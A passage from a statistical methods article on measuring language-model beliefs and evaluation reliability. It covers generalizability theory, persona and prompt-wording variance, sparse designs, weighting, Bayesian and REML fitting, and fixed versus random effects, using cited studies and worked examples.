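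Naive standard errors are also far too small in real data. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that when language models judged texts for safety or political ideology, standard errors that ignored the choice of prompt and judge were 53–70% smaller than those that included it. Messing also took 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and had three models judge them with five prompts each. With 2,000 contests, 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt contained the average over all fifteen combinations only 78% of the time. This was worse than with 100 contests, because more data narrowed the interval around the answer for that one judge and prompt.

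### Personas or wordings?

Personas are the largest source of error in the table above, but that depends on the estimand. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, had ten language models play 100 shoppers and asked whether each would buy what a customer had described. The product was either sneakers or boots, and each had dozens of paraphrases. With 50 personas and the same number of queries, five paraphrases with 20 repeats each detected a difference between the products 49% of the time for Mistral's 14B model, while 20 paraphrases with five repeats each did so every time. For the 8B model, the figures were 16% and 67%. Going from ten personas to 50, with five paraphrases and five repeats, never raised the detection rate by more than four points.

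Personas mattered so little because Helm and Priebe compared each shopper's answers about one product with the same shopper's answers about another. A shopper's tendency to say "yes" cancels out because it affects the answers about both sneakers and boots. The effect of a paraphrase doesn't cancel, since the two products have different paraphrases and a phrase that attracts one shopper tends to attract the others too. Likewise, a researcher comparing two claims about the minimum wage should use most of her budget to test more wordings. To estimate the average belief in a single claim, she needs many personas, because their tendencies to say "yes" no longer cancel.

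Helm and Priebe also showed that ignoring these shared shifts can produce many false positives. They split the sneaker paraphrases, which all described the same product, into two halves and tested whether shoppers preferred one half. With 50 personas, five paraphrases per half and five repeats, a standard test that treats personas as independent reported a preference more than half the time for seven of the ten models, when it should have done so 5% of the time. A test that treats the paraphrases as the independent units reported one close to 5% of the time.

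Adding personas also has diminishing returns. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), the error in predicting people's survey answers fell quickly over the first few sampled personas and then levelled off. Results from small samples also depended on which personas were sampled.

### Generalizability theory as a planning method

The calculation for 200 answers is a small example of generalizability theory. To plan a study with this theory, a researcher first names the *object of measurement*, the things she wants to tell apart by their scores. These are students in an exam, personas in a study of role-play, and perhaps claims in a survey of a model's opinions. The other things that vary, such as wordings and repeats, are *facets*. She then defines the *universe of admissible observations*, the set of conditions she would accept as equally good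 ways to measure the same thing.

A pilot, called a generalizability study or G-study, estimates the variance components. A decision study, or D-study, puts those estimates into a formula like the one above to project the precision of other designs. This needs no new data, so a researcher can compare hundreds of designs before choosing one to run.

A D-study usually reports one of two reliability coefficients. Both divide the variance between objects by that variance plus error, so they run from 0 to 1, but they count different things as error. Take personas as the objects, with five wordings and four repeats. The *generalizability coefficient* is

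E*ρ*² = 225 / (225 + 36/5 + 225/20) = 0.92

It leaves out the variance between wordings, because a wording that raises every persona by eight points doesn't change their order. The *dependability coefficient* includes it:

Φ = 225 / (225 + 36/5 + 225/20 + 64/5) = 0.88

The generalizability coefficient is enough for testing whether the restaurant owner accepts the claim more than the union organiser does. Concluding that the owner's belief is above 50% requires the dependability coefficient, because a different set of wordings might have lowered every persona's estimate. With one answer per persona, the generalizability coefficient is 0.46 and the dependability coefficient is 0.41, which is the persona ICC for single answers.

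These coefficients describe how well the study distinguishes personas. The plan with ten personas has a coefficient of 0.92, but its overall average could easily be off by ten points. The 25-by-8 plan estimates the average more accurately, but its coefficient is lower, at 0.87, because it collects only eight answers from each persona. A researcher who wants both an accurate average and clear distinctions between personas has to decide which matters more.

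### What the tutorial adds

Kishore, whose simulated English requests appeared earlier, works through the whole procedure in a tutorial from November 2026. In the data set, three language models each score 120 requests five times with each of four prompts. Kishore generated all the scores from variances chosen in advance, so the results illustrate the method but don't show how real models behave.

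| Prompts | Models | Repeats | Scores per request | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | .74 | .67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | .78 | .71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | .84 | .78 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | .88 | .84 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | .93 | .90 |

The agreement of .93 between repeats, mentioned earlier, falls to .74 for a single score when the choice of prompt and model counts as error. Five repeats raise it only to .78, while four scores, from two prompts on each of two models, raise it to .88. Adding a second model helped more than adding prompts to the same model because the largest source of error in the simulation was disagreement between models about which requests were better.

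The result also depends on whether the three models are a sample or the whole population of interest. If Kishore treats them as fixed, the coefficient for four prompts and three models rises from .93 to .98, because the models' lasting disagreements about particular requests now count as part of what the study measures. The scores are the same, but the conclusion now covers only those three models. Similarly, if the ten personas in the minimum-wage plan are the only ones of interest, the 22.5 drops out of the variance and the standard error falls from 6.1 to 3.8.

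A facet can be fixed at one level and random at another. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, analysed real scores from two human and seven AI raters for 120 pieces of writing by 30 students of Chinese. They treated the two task types, stories and emails, as fixed because every version of the exam includes both, and the particular stories and emails as random because these change with each version. Human scores were more reliable overall, and combining them with AI scores improved reliability.

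A reliability coefficient is a ratio, so it also depends on how much the objects being measured differ. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) counted the brands that chatbots recommended, with five repeats per prompt. Reliability was .96 across 250 different questions but .27 across five versions of one question about gifts, with an interval from 0 to .52. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the method and uses the paper to withdraw earlier results that came from synthetic data, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. The contrast is unsurprising, because different questions call for very different numbers of brands, while versions of one question should all get about the same number, which leaves little real variation to measure. A low coefficient across versions might therefore mean that the model answers them consistently.

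Scores can be highly reliable without measuring the right thing. Kishore simulated models and human raters, and gave only the models a preference for long answers. That preference raised the variance between requests, which made the models' scores look more reliable.

### Which wordings count as equivalent

Everything above assumes that the wordings are interchangeable. Messing requires prompts to share the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Such a rule can greatly affect the results, as it did on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and effects involving the prompt made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Messing excluded a fifth prompt, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter and produced many replies that were cut off before they reached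 an answer. If those replies had counted as wrong, the share of the variance due to prompts would have been 70%.

In ordinary language, it is harder to tell a paraphrase from a change in meaning. Helm and Priebe used a language model to write and check their 50 paraphrases of a wish to buy sneakers. The list includes "I'm interested in buying a pair of running shoes" and a request for "stylish sneakers". A shopper might reasonably treat either as a different product, so some of the variation in answers across the paraphrases may be a sensible response to a change in meaning.

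"Raising a city's minimum wage increases unemployment there" differs in meaning from the running claim, because employment can fall without unemployment rising if the people who lose their jobs stop looking for work. Including that sentence as a paraphrase would inflate the variance between wordings, and the average would describe a mixture of two beliefs. Conversely, using forty versions that differ only in punctuation would make the model look more consistent than it is. Kishore advises fixing the content first, then varying features that shouldn't matter, such as word order and the form of the requested answer, and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent. For beliefs, however, the form of the answer matters, so researchers should keep it constant within one analysis.

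### How far to trust a pilot

A standard deviation estimated from a few units is very imprecise. Suppose a pilot measures ten personas without error and finds a standard deviation of 15 points between them. If the personas come from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true value is 10 to 27 points. With 30 personas it would be 12 to 20, and with three it would be 8 to 94. For the ten-persona pilot, uncertainty about personas alone means the original plan's projected standard error of 6.1 could be anywhere from 5.0 to 9.5.

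Kishore's intervals have the same problem. The variance between the three language models was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Wordings are easy to add, so Kishore suggests using six to ten of them. There are far fewer suitable language models, so treating them as fixed effects may be the only defensible option.

Bayesian methods carry this uncertainty through to the reliability coefficient. The analyst starts with a broad distribution of plausible values for each standard deviation and updates it with the data. The result, the *posterior*, is a large collection of possible sets of variance components, with more sets near the values that fit the data better. Calculating the coefficient for each set gives a best estimate and a range.

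Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, did this for 16 language models that rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. They gave each model three kinds of prompt: basic instructions, a request to reason step by step, and instructions with more detail about the ratings. They then squared the difference between each rating and an estimate of how much the teacher's pupils had learned. This squared error, for a given transcript and rating criterion, was their object of measurement, because they wanted to know how consistently the models made errors in the same places. Averaged over all 16 models and three prompts, the generalizability coefficient was 0.66, give or take 0.02.

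That is a narrow range for a study with only three prompts. The generalizability coefficient leaves out the general difference between prompts, which the study could hardly estimate. That component's share of the variance had a median of 2% and a 95% interval from 0 to 58%. Hardy and Kim take the long upper tail as a sign that prompts are brittle and occasionally add large errors. But a variance estimated from three prompts has a long upper tail even when none of them is brittle, so the interval mostly shows that three prompts are too few.

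A rough pilot can still show which parts of the design are worth expanding. In one of Messing's tests, a small pilot led to the same general advice as a full study eight times its size. For a safety benchmark, Messing projected that going from one prompt and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5% or so, at 120 times the original cost. Conclusions like these hold even if the individual variance estimates are far off, but it is sensible to repeat the projection with the pessimistic end of each variance's interval before settling on a sample size.

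### Leaving most combinations empty

A crossed design uses up answers quickly, because each new persona has to answer in every wording. A *sparse* design uses only some of the combinations. With the same 200 answers, the researcher could use 100 personas and 40 wordings, give each persona two wordings, and have five personas answer in each wording. The variance is then

15²/100 + 8²/40 + 6²/200 + 15²/200 = 5.2

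and the standard error is 2.3 points, about half that of the best crossed design. She pays for this in other ways. Somebody has to write and check 40 wordings. Two answers say little about any one persona, so its estimate leans heavily on the others. And without repeats she can't separate the interaction from chance, though asking again in a few of the contexts would fix that.

In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) brought sparse designs to language model testing with PromptEval. Most benchmarks at the time used only one or a few prompt templates. The researchers wanted to estimate the whole distribution of a model's scores over 100 templates, but running every template on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions takes 1.4 million answers per model.

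PromptEval picks a template that has had the fewest answers so far, and pairs it with one of the least-used questions that the template hasn't yet had. It repeats this until the budget runs out, so that no template or question has much more data than the others. Then it fits the item response equation from earlier, with every sensitivity set to 1,

logit Pr(correct) = *θ*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ

where *θ*ᵢ describes how well template *i* works and *β*ⱼ is the difficulty of question *j*. A template that happened to get hard questions doesn't suffer for it, because the other templates' results show that those questions were hard. The equation predicts the missing answers, and the estimated score for each template combines these predictions with the real results. More elaborate versions also use features of the template, such as its line breaks or a numerical summary of its meaning, to estimate *θ*ᵢ.

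PromptEval accurately estimated the spread of scores over all 100 templates with only as many answers as it takes to run two templates in full. Often 200 answers per subject were enough to estimate the median, but the best and worst few per cent of templates needed more. Maia Polo and colleagues left open how to choose the templates, and their estimates apply only to the given set, not to all the templates someone might have written.

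To use the method for beliefs, a researcher would replace templates with wordings and questions with personas. However, the equation has no interaction term, so it assumes that a wording shifts every persona by the same number of logits. That was false for the nine contexts in the original minimum-wage table. If the default assistant's answers to wording B had been missing from that table, an equation of this kind would have estimated a yes-rate of 36%, when the actual rate was 58%. A sparse design therefore works well for averages over many contexts, but a researcher who cares about a specific context should collect answers in it.

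*SparseEval* (2026) reduces the number of questions needed by choosing and weighting a small set that represents the full test. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses the case where a developer tries many prompts and reports the best score. That score is usually too high because it came out highest partly by chance, and the paper's method corrects both the score and its margin of error. PromptEval wasn't designed for that case. A researcher who searched for the wording that drew the most agreement, and then reported that agreement as the model's belief, would need a similar correction.

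### Weights decide whose average it is

So far every persona has counted equally. Suppose that three personas have average beliefs of 30%, 60% and 90%. With equal weights, the population-level belief is 60%. If the personas account for 10%, 20% and 70% of real use, it is

0.1 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.7 × 90 = 78%

As with the 45% and 41% for the first model, each figure is correct for its own population.

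Survey researchers have long used the same calculation, which they call *post-stratification*. If a sample has too few young people, they estimate the average opinion in each age group and then weight the groups by their shares in the census. This works only if the shares are accurate and the people sampled from each group are typical of it. A hierarchical model helps when some groups are small, because partial pooling makes their estimates less noisy before the weighting. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates how much of the web contains AI-written text by fitting a hierarchical model to a sample of pages and then weighting each group of pages by its size. It notes that "the choice of target determines the question answered".

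Post-stratification can also correct for missing data. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrites test questions in the styles of different personas, and some of the rewrites fail. If rewrites of hard questions fail more often, the remaining questions make a model look too capable. To correct for this, the paper sorts the original questions into ten groups by difficulty and restores each group's original share. A belief study could do something similar if a model refused to answer mainly when playing certain personas, as long as there were some usable answers for each type of persona.

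The choice of weights can affect a conclusion as well as an average. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compares people with language models in an experiment on affordable housing. The main result was a difference between homeowners and renters, which was −0.285 for people and −0.242 for the model Qwen when every group counted equally. Weighting the groups by their size in the human sample changed these to −0.298 and −0.185, so the gap between people and Qwen grew from 0.044 to 0.114, though Qwen was still the closest of the models. Equal weights were registered in advance, and the paper treats the reweighted result only as a check. This is the right order because a researcher who chooses weights after seeing the results can pick the more convenient answer.

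Data on real use are hard to get. Martorell and colleagues weighted their 24 language models by a month of requests on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, although its customers may not be typical. One model received 40% of the weight. The *effective number* of units, a common measure of such unevenness, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It would be 24 if all the models counted equally, but here it was 5.3. The weighted average describes actual use better than an unweighted one, but it provides little more evidence about models in general than an unweighted average of five models would.

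For weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the effective number of personas is 1.9. If the researcher collects 100 answers from each of the three, the weighted average has the same sampling error as a simple average of 185 answers. Collecting 30, 60 and 210 instead reduces the error to that of a simple average of 300. But if a reader then wants the equally weighted average, its error is that of a simple average of only about 164 answers, so an uneven allocation makes sense only when the researcher is confident about the population.

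## Fitting and checking the model, and what economists do instead

The worked example started from a mean and three standard deviations. In a real study, software has to estimate these from the answers, using one of two main methods. The methods give much the same result when there are hundreds of personas, but with three or four, the result depends heavily on the method and its settings.

### Maximum likelihood and Bayesian fitting

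*Maximum likelihood* finds the mean and standard deviations that make the observed answers most probable. It can't also estimate each persona's deviation this way. *Hierarchical priors*, a page in the guide to the free modelling program Stan, explains that the fit would seem to improve without limit as the deviations and their spread shrank to zero together. Fitting software therefore averages over all possible deviations.

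Maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the spread between personas because it in effect divides the squared deviations by the number of personas. *Restricted maximum likelihood*, or REML, in effect divides by one fewer, as the first variance calculation did. In the nine-context table, the three persona averages of 40%, 20% and 75% have logits of −0.41, −1.39 and 1.10. If we treat these as exact, the standard deviation between personas is 1.02 under maximum likelihood and 1.25 under REML. The package lme4 offers REML for numerical answers such as stated probabilities, but not for yes-or-no answers, so it still tends to underestimate the spread for those.

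The alternative is *Bayesian* fitting, which uses the answers to update a starting distribution called the *prior*. Running both methods is an easy check. Hardy and Kim fitted their equation with Bayesian software and again with REML. The variance components had the same order and similar sizes, so the prior had not determined the result. The tidyverse guide to vitals, an R package for testing language models, also fits one equation both ways, with very similar code.

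### What three personas can tell

The table shows the Bayesian estimate of the standard deviation between personas, in logits, under three priors, using the same three persona averages each time. A half-normal prior is the upper half of a bell curve centred on zero, and its scale sets how quickly large values become implausible.

| Prior for the standard deviation | Median estimate | 95% interval |
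|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with no upper limit | 2.6 | 0.8 to 57 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.3 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

With a standard deviation of 57 logits, almost every persona would answer "yes" every time or "no" every time. Data from three personas can't rule that out, so the estimate under the uniform prior still includes that value. The narrowest prior gives a precise estimate, but almost all of that precision comes from the prior.

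*Comment on Article by Browne and Draper* (Gelman, 2006) demonstrates this with a study of coaching for a college admission test in eight schools. A uniform prior worked well with all eight schools. With only the first three, it gave the standard deviation between schools a long tail of unreasonably high values, though 100 points was a realistic maximum. Gelman replaced it with a prior that gradually discounts values above about 50, and recommends something similar whenever there are fewer than about five groups.

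Gelman also distinguishes the spread among the groups in a study from the spread in the population they came from. The three persona averages have a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The 300 answers from each persona are enough to estimate that well, so the uncertainty is about untested personas.

*CoMPASS* (2026) shows how hard it is to conclude that personas don't matter. It uses four simulated users, aged 22 to 58, to test whether eight chatbots encourage users to treat them as companions. The personas here talk to the chatbot rather than being played by it, but the statistics are the same. After accounting for the chatbot and the type of conversation, the choice of user explained only 3.1% of the remaining variance. The researchers had preregistered a rule to call this source negligible only if its standard deviation was below 15% of the residual standard deviation. It was 20%,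 so they called it minor and noted that four users are few.

Rules of thumb for the minimum number of groups vary widely. According to Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, ecologists ask for five to eight, psychologists for 10–20 and sociologists for 30–50. They simulated plants growing at different temperatures on two to eight mountains. With few mountains, the variance estimates were poor, but tests of the average effect of temperature remained fairly reliable. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, reached a similar conclusion. A researcher who shows the same article to every persona should therefore be able to test its average effect fairly reliably, even with few personas. This doesn't extend to the population-level belief, because its standard error depends directly on the persona variance.

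### The HiBayES workflow

HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, sets out Bayesian fitting in eight steps. For a study of personas they would be:

1. Choose a distribution that suits the answers, such as the binomial for the number of "yes" answers in each context.
2. Write the equation, with its levels and priors.
3. Simulate answers from the priors alone. If nearly every simulated persona says "yes" 0% or 100% of the time, the priors are too wide.
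4. Fit the equation by drawing samples from the posterior. Luettgau and colleagues run four separate chains of samples, discard the first 2,000 from each and keep the next 2,000–4,000.
5. Check the fit. A statistic called R-hat should be close to 1, which means that the chains agree, and there should be almost no "divergences", places where the sampler lost track of the posterior's shape. Then simulate answers from the fitted equation and compare them with the real ones.
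6. Fit alternative equations, for example with and without the interaction.
7. Compare how well each should predict new data.
8. Report the estimates and their uncertainty.

An analyst who finds a problem at step 3 or 5 goes back to step 2.

In one example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model put its accuracy at 47% for coding, with a 95% interval of 44% to 49%, and 84% for reasoning, with an interval of 83% to 85%. Averaging all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model's overall estimate is halfway between the accuracies for the two domains. The simple average estimates a different quantity, because it weights questions equally instead of domains, though Luettgau and colleagues call it an overestimate.

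The example also shows why step 3 matters. The prior for the standard deviation between domains is half-normal with a scale of 0.1 logits, which implies that domains differ by only a few percentage points. The actual accuracies are 1.78 logits apart, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.26. Because there are only two domains, the prior pulls the estimate down to roughly 0.35. This hardly affects the estimates for coding and reasoning, which are each based on more than a thousand answers, but it would make a prediction for a third domain far too confident.

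They also treat two results as equivalent if one 95% interval lies entirely inside the other, but this rule needs care. A persona with only a few answers might have an interval of 20% to 80%, which would contain a well-measured persona's 45% to 55% whether or not the two agree. It is safer to calculate the difference between the personas in every posterior sample and call them equivalent only if the difference nearly always falls within a margin chosen in advance.

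### DEPART's case for a Bayesian crossed model

*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tests seven language models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. Models, benchmarks and languages are crossed, much as models, claims and personas might be in a study of beliefs.

They give three reasons for using a Bayesian crossed model. First, they wanted to estimate a separate variance for each source of variation. Second, many combinations of language and benchmark had very few scores. With such data, maximum-likelihood software often fails to find a solution, and a separate coefficient for every combination would fit noise. Priors and partial pooling keep the estimates stable. Third, psycholinguists already analyse crossed data with random effects.

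The sparse combinations are the strongest reason to fit the model with Bayesian methods. The posterior also gives a range for any quantity calculated from several variances. For instance, features such as a language's script and family explained 79% of the variance between languages on knowledge tests, with a 90% interval of 57% to 93%. Resampling the data could also produce an interval, but with so many sparse combinations, some of the refits would probably fail.

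The interactions changed the conclusions. On knowledge tests, 67% of the variance came from consistent differences between models. On reasoning tests that share fell to 13%, and 46% came from the interaction between model and benchmark, so a single average reasoning score is not very informative about a model. Uppadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that seven models is a small sample, and that their priors strongly affect the estimates of how individual models respond to a language's features.

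### What goes wrong, and how it shows

Software sometimes estimates the variance between personas at exactly zero, and lme4 then warns of a "singular fit". The zero means that the personas' averages differ no more than interaction and chance would make them differ anyway, and rarely that the personas agree. If four personas came from a population with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each answered four times in each of five wordings, with the interaction and chance variation from the pilot study, the estimate would still be zero about a quarter of the time. Accepting the zero makes the other results look too certain. In simulations by Oberpriller and colleagues where the effect of temperature varied between mountains, singular fits gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They advise switching to a separate intercept for each group when the warning appears.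 A Bayesian fit shows a range of values starting near zero. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, describes priors that keep the estimate above zero for anyone who needs a single value.

A histogram of yes-rates by context shows whether answers pile up at 0 or 100%. If a persona always answers "yes", its separate intercept has no finite estimate, and the software reports a huge coefficient and standard error. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) recommends a weak prior to prevent this. When many contexts sit at both extremes, a normal distribution of deviations may also fit badly. Luettgau and colleagues found this problem in GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, where models usually either passed a task on every attempt or failed it every time. They let each task's success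 rate follow a Beta distribution, which can pile up at both ends, and this predicted the results better than the ordinary binomial did.

A few extreme answers can also create most of a variance component. To check for this, the analyst can refit the equation without each group in turn. In Żatuchin's sentiment data, the language of the question accounted for 26% of the variance. Leaving out English reduced this share to 5%, while leaving out any one of the other seven languages raised it to 27–28%. English had produced 591 of the 668 negative scores, and Żatuchin could not tell whether the answers themselves were more negative or the scoring program treated English differently.

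Refusals are missing data, and a table of refusal rates by persona and wording shows whether they are spread evenly. *CoMPASS* planned 9,600 chatbot replies but observed 7,516, because some conversations ended early after repeated refusals and others after the chatbot fully went along with the user. A mixed model can allow for refusal rates that differ between personas and wordings, but not for a difference, within one context, between the answers given and those that refusals replaced. It helps to calculate the range of possible yes-rates, which in the earlier example with 60 refusals in 100 attempts runs from 30% if every refusal replaced a "no" to 90% if every one replaced a "yes".

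An analyst can detect an interaction hidden in the residual by comparing the fitted rates with the actual ones. In the nine-context table, adding the average effects of persona and wording gives the default assistant 48% in wording B and 32% in wording C. The actual rates are 58% and 22%. Both fitted rates are off by 10 points, but chance explains only four or five. Uppadhyay and colleagues could not check for a three-way interaction this way because they had only one score for each combination of model, benchmark and language.

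Companies sometimes update a model without changing the name researchers use to access it. Żatuchin's records identify the systems only as "openai", "gemini" and "perplexity", without a version. If a researcher questions the restaurant owner in March and the union organiser in April, an update in between will look like a difference between personas. Researchers can detect such an update by a jump over time in the answers to an identical prompt. They should request a dated version where the company offers one, ask the questions in random order, and repeat a few prompts every day.

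Even without an update, answers from the same conversation can be correlated. Li and Ding had three models accept or reject 30 research proposals in one conversation, and repeated this 200 times in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 67% of proposals that followed an acceptance and 73% of those that followed a rejection. The models were also stricter in some conversations than in others, with a variance between conversations of 0.4 to 1.2 on the logit scale. The persona variance in the worked example was 1.0, so asking about many claims in one conversation could add as much variation as changing the persona. Collecting each answer in a separate conversation avoids the correlation.

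### Predicting a persona that the analysis has not seen

An equation can fit the tested personas well and still predict new ones badly. To check, the analyst removes every answer from one persona, refits the equation, predicts a 95% range for that persona's yes-rate and sees whether the real rate falls inside. She repeats this for each persona. With 40 personas, about 38 of the real rates should fall inside their ranges. If only 30 do, the estimated spread between personas is too small, or the personas form clusters that a single normal distribution can't describe. If all 40 fall well inside, the estimated spread is probably too large.

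The check has to leave out whole personas. Li and Ding collected 100 new conversations and simulated what their fitted equations predicted for them. The simulations' 95% ranges contained 34 of the 36 quantities that described how each judgement depended on earlier ones. This is strong evidence about new orderings, but it doesn't test new proposals, because the conversations used the same 30 as before. Step 7 of Luettgau and colleagues' HiBayES workflow has a similar limit, because its measure estimates how well an equation would predict more answers from the same groups. Uppadhyay and colleagues did leave out entire languages, and a separate machine-learning method predicted accuracy in a missing language to within about four percentage points on knowledge tests and seven on reasoning tests.

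This check is useless with only three personas. If we remove the restaurant owner from the nine-context table, the other two personas average 30%, and the 95% prediction interval for the owner is 30% plus or minus 220 percentage points.

### Persona prompts with leading wordings

Using a random effect for persona means assuming that each persona's deviation is unrelated to the other predictors. Economists often doubt this assumption. For example, a state with a high minimum wage may differ from other states in many ways that no data set records, and treating those differences as random draws could bias the estimated effect of the minimum wage.

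The same thing can happen with prompts. Suppose a researcher has 40 personas, half of them employers and half employees, and each gives a probability for the minimum-wage claim in answer to five prompts. Some prompts contain a leading phrase, "As any economist will tell you". It appears in four of every employer's five prompts but only one of every employee's, perhaps because the person who wrote them found that it suited employers. In neutral wording, the employers average 70% and the employees 40%, and the phrase adds 10 points for everyone. The researcher's equation has a term for the phrase but none for employer status. (All the figures are invented. The standard deviation is 10 points between personas of the same type and 18 points between one persona's answers.)

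Economists would give each persona its own intercept *α*ᵢ:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *α*ᵢ + *βx*ᵢⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

where *x* is 1 if prompt *j* contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't. Subtracting each persona's averages removes the intercept:

*y*ᵢⱼ − *ȳ*ᵢ = *β*(*x*ᵢⱼ − *x̄*ᵢ) + (*ε*ᵢⱼ − *ε̄*ᵢ)

The estimate of *β* therefore comes only from comparing each persona's answers with and without the phrase, so any lasting difference between personas cancels out. A random-effects equation also uses comparisons between personas. Over all their prompts, the employers average 78% and the employees 42%. The employers' share of leading prompts is also 0.6 higher, so the 36-point gap would suggest that the phrase adds 36/0.6 = 60 points. The random-effects estimate is a weighted average of the correct 10 points and this misleading 60.

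| Method | Effect of the phrase | Average belief in neutral wording | Gap between employers and employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No term for persona | 28 | 46% | 19 |
| Random effect for persona | 15 | 53% | 27 |
| Separate intercept for each persona | 10 | 55% | 30 |

A term for employer status would also solve the problem here, but only because we know it is the cause. Separate intercepts account for any lasting difference, including one nobody recorded.

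Jerry Hausman proposed a test in 1978 for deciding between the two approaches. If the assumption behind random effects is true, both estimates should be close, and the random-effects estimate should be the more precise. For a single coefficient the test statistic is

*H* = (*β*ₛ − *β*ᵣ)² / (Var(*β*ₛ) − Var(*β*ᵣ))

where *β*ₛ comes from separate intercepts and *β*ᵣ from random effects. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. In this example *H* is about 23. With four personas instead of 40, it would be only about 2.3, although the bias would be the same. Passing the test in a small study is therefore weak evidence that random effects are safe.

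Yair Mundlak showed, also in 1978, that there is no need to choose. His *correlated random effects* equation adds each persona's average of the predictor:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *βx*ᵢⱼ + *γx̄*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

*β* is again 10, as with separate intercepts. The new coefficient *γ* is 50, the difference between the misleading 60 and the correct 10. If *γ* were zero, ordinary random effects would be fine, so testing whether *γ* is zero serves the same purpose as Hausman's test. The equation also keeps the persona variance and can include lasting attributes such as employer status, whose effect separate intercepts would absorb.

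None of these methods works if every employer prompt is leading and every employee prompt is neutral, because no persona then gets both kinds of prompt. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) has a version of this problem. Two language models each rewrote complaints once in the style of each persona. Persona effects that appeared in both models' rewrites accounted for 1.6% of the variance within complaints. Another 39% could have come from the persona or from the accidental wording of a particular rewrite, and the design can't separate the two.

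A researcher can assign phrases to personas at random, which economists can't do with minimum wages and states. In a balanced crossed design, every persona has the same share of leading prompts, and all three methods in the table give the same estimate of 10 points. The methods give different estimates when the researcher collects existing persona prompts or writes each one separately, or when refusals remove answers unevenly.

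When each persona gives only a few yes-or-no answers, a logit equation with a separate intercept for each persona exaggerates the effect of the phrase. Economists avoid this with a *conditional* logit, which uses only the personas that gave both answers and so discards those with the firmest beliefs.

### Clustered standard errors

A researcher who only wants the average belief and an honest margin of error can take a simple average and correct its standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed this for tests of language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set. Related questions, such as several about one passage of text, form a cluster. With *n* scores *s* and an average of *s̄*, the formula is

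SE² = SE₀² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

where SE₀ is the standard error for independent scores and the sum runs over all pairs of different scores in the same cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For Anthropic's models on the reading test DROP, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

In a belief study, each persona would be a cluster. For the earlier plan with ten personas, five wordings and four repeats, clustering by persona gives a standard error of about 4.9 points instead of the correct 6.1. The estimate is too low because each wording affects all personas at once, so answers in different clusters are correlated. Economists handle this with two-way clustering, which adds the variance from clustering by persona to the variance from clustering by wording, then subtracts the part that both count.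 But five wordings are too few for this method to work well.

Luettgau and colleagues welcome error bars but criticise Miller's method for relying on large samples. They say it needs at least 20–30 data points per group, which is expensive when a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. This criticism is fair for small studies, and for personas the number of clusters matters most. They also object that the method assumes normally distributed data, but only the average has to be roughly normal, and it will be with many independent clusters. A shortage of personas is a problem for a Bayesian model too, because its estimates then depend more on the prior. With dozens of personas and wordings, clustered standard errors are a good choice for anyone who distrusts the assumptions of a mixed model, although they don't show how much of the variation comes from each source.

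### Choices between options

Economists use the *mixed logit* to study choices between options that differ in several ways at once, such as train journeys with different prices and durations. A belief study could ask each persona which of two cities is more likely to lose jobs. The cities would differ in the size of the minimum-wage rise and in how many years it takes to come into force. The probability that persona *i* picks city *j* is

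Pr(*j*) = exp(*b*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*b*ᵢ · *x*ₖ)

where *x*ⱼ lists the attributes of city *j*, *b*ᵢ holds the weights that persona *i* gives them, and the sum covers all the options. The weights vary between personas according to a distribution that the analyst estimates. With two options, this is the same as a mixed-effects logit with a random slope for each difference in attributes.

Suppose the average weights are 0.08 for each percentage point of the rise and −0.3 for each year of delay. City A raises its minimum wage by 20% after one year and city B by 10% after three years. City A scores 0.08 × 20 − 0.3 = 1.3 and city B scores −0.1, so a persona with average weights picks city A 80% of the time. If the weight on the size of the rise has a standard deviation of 0.06 across personas, about 9% of personas treat a bigger rise as less likely to eliminate jobs.

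This shows what a belief depends on and how that differs between personas. It can't show whether a persona thinks job losses are likely at all, because adding the same amount to both cities' scores doesn't change how they compare.

### A persona that nobody has tried

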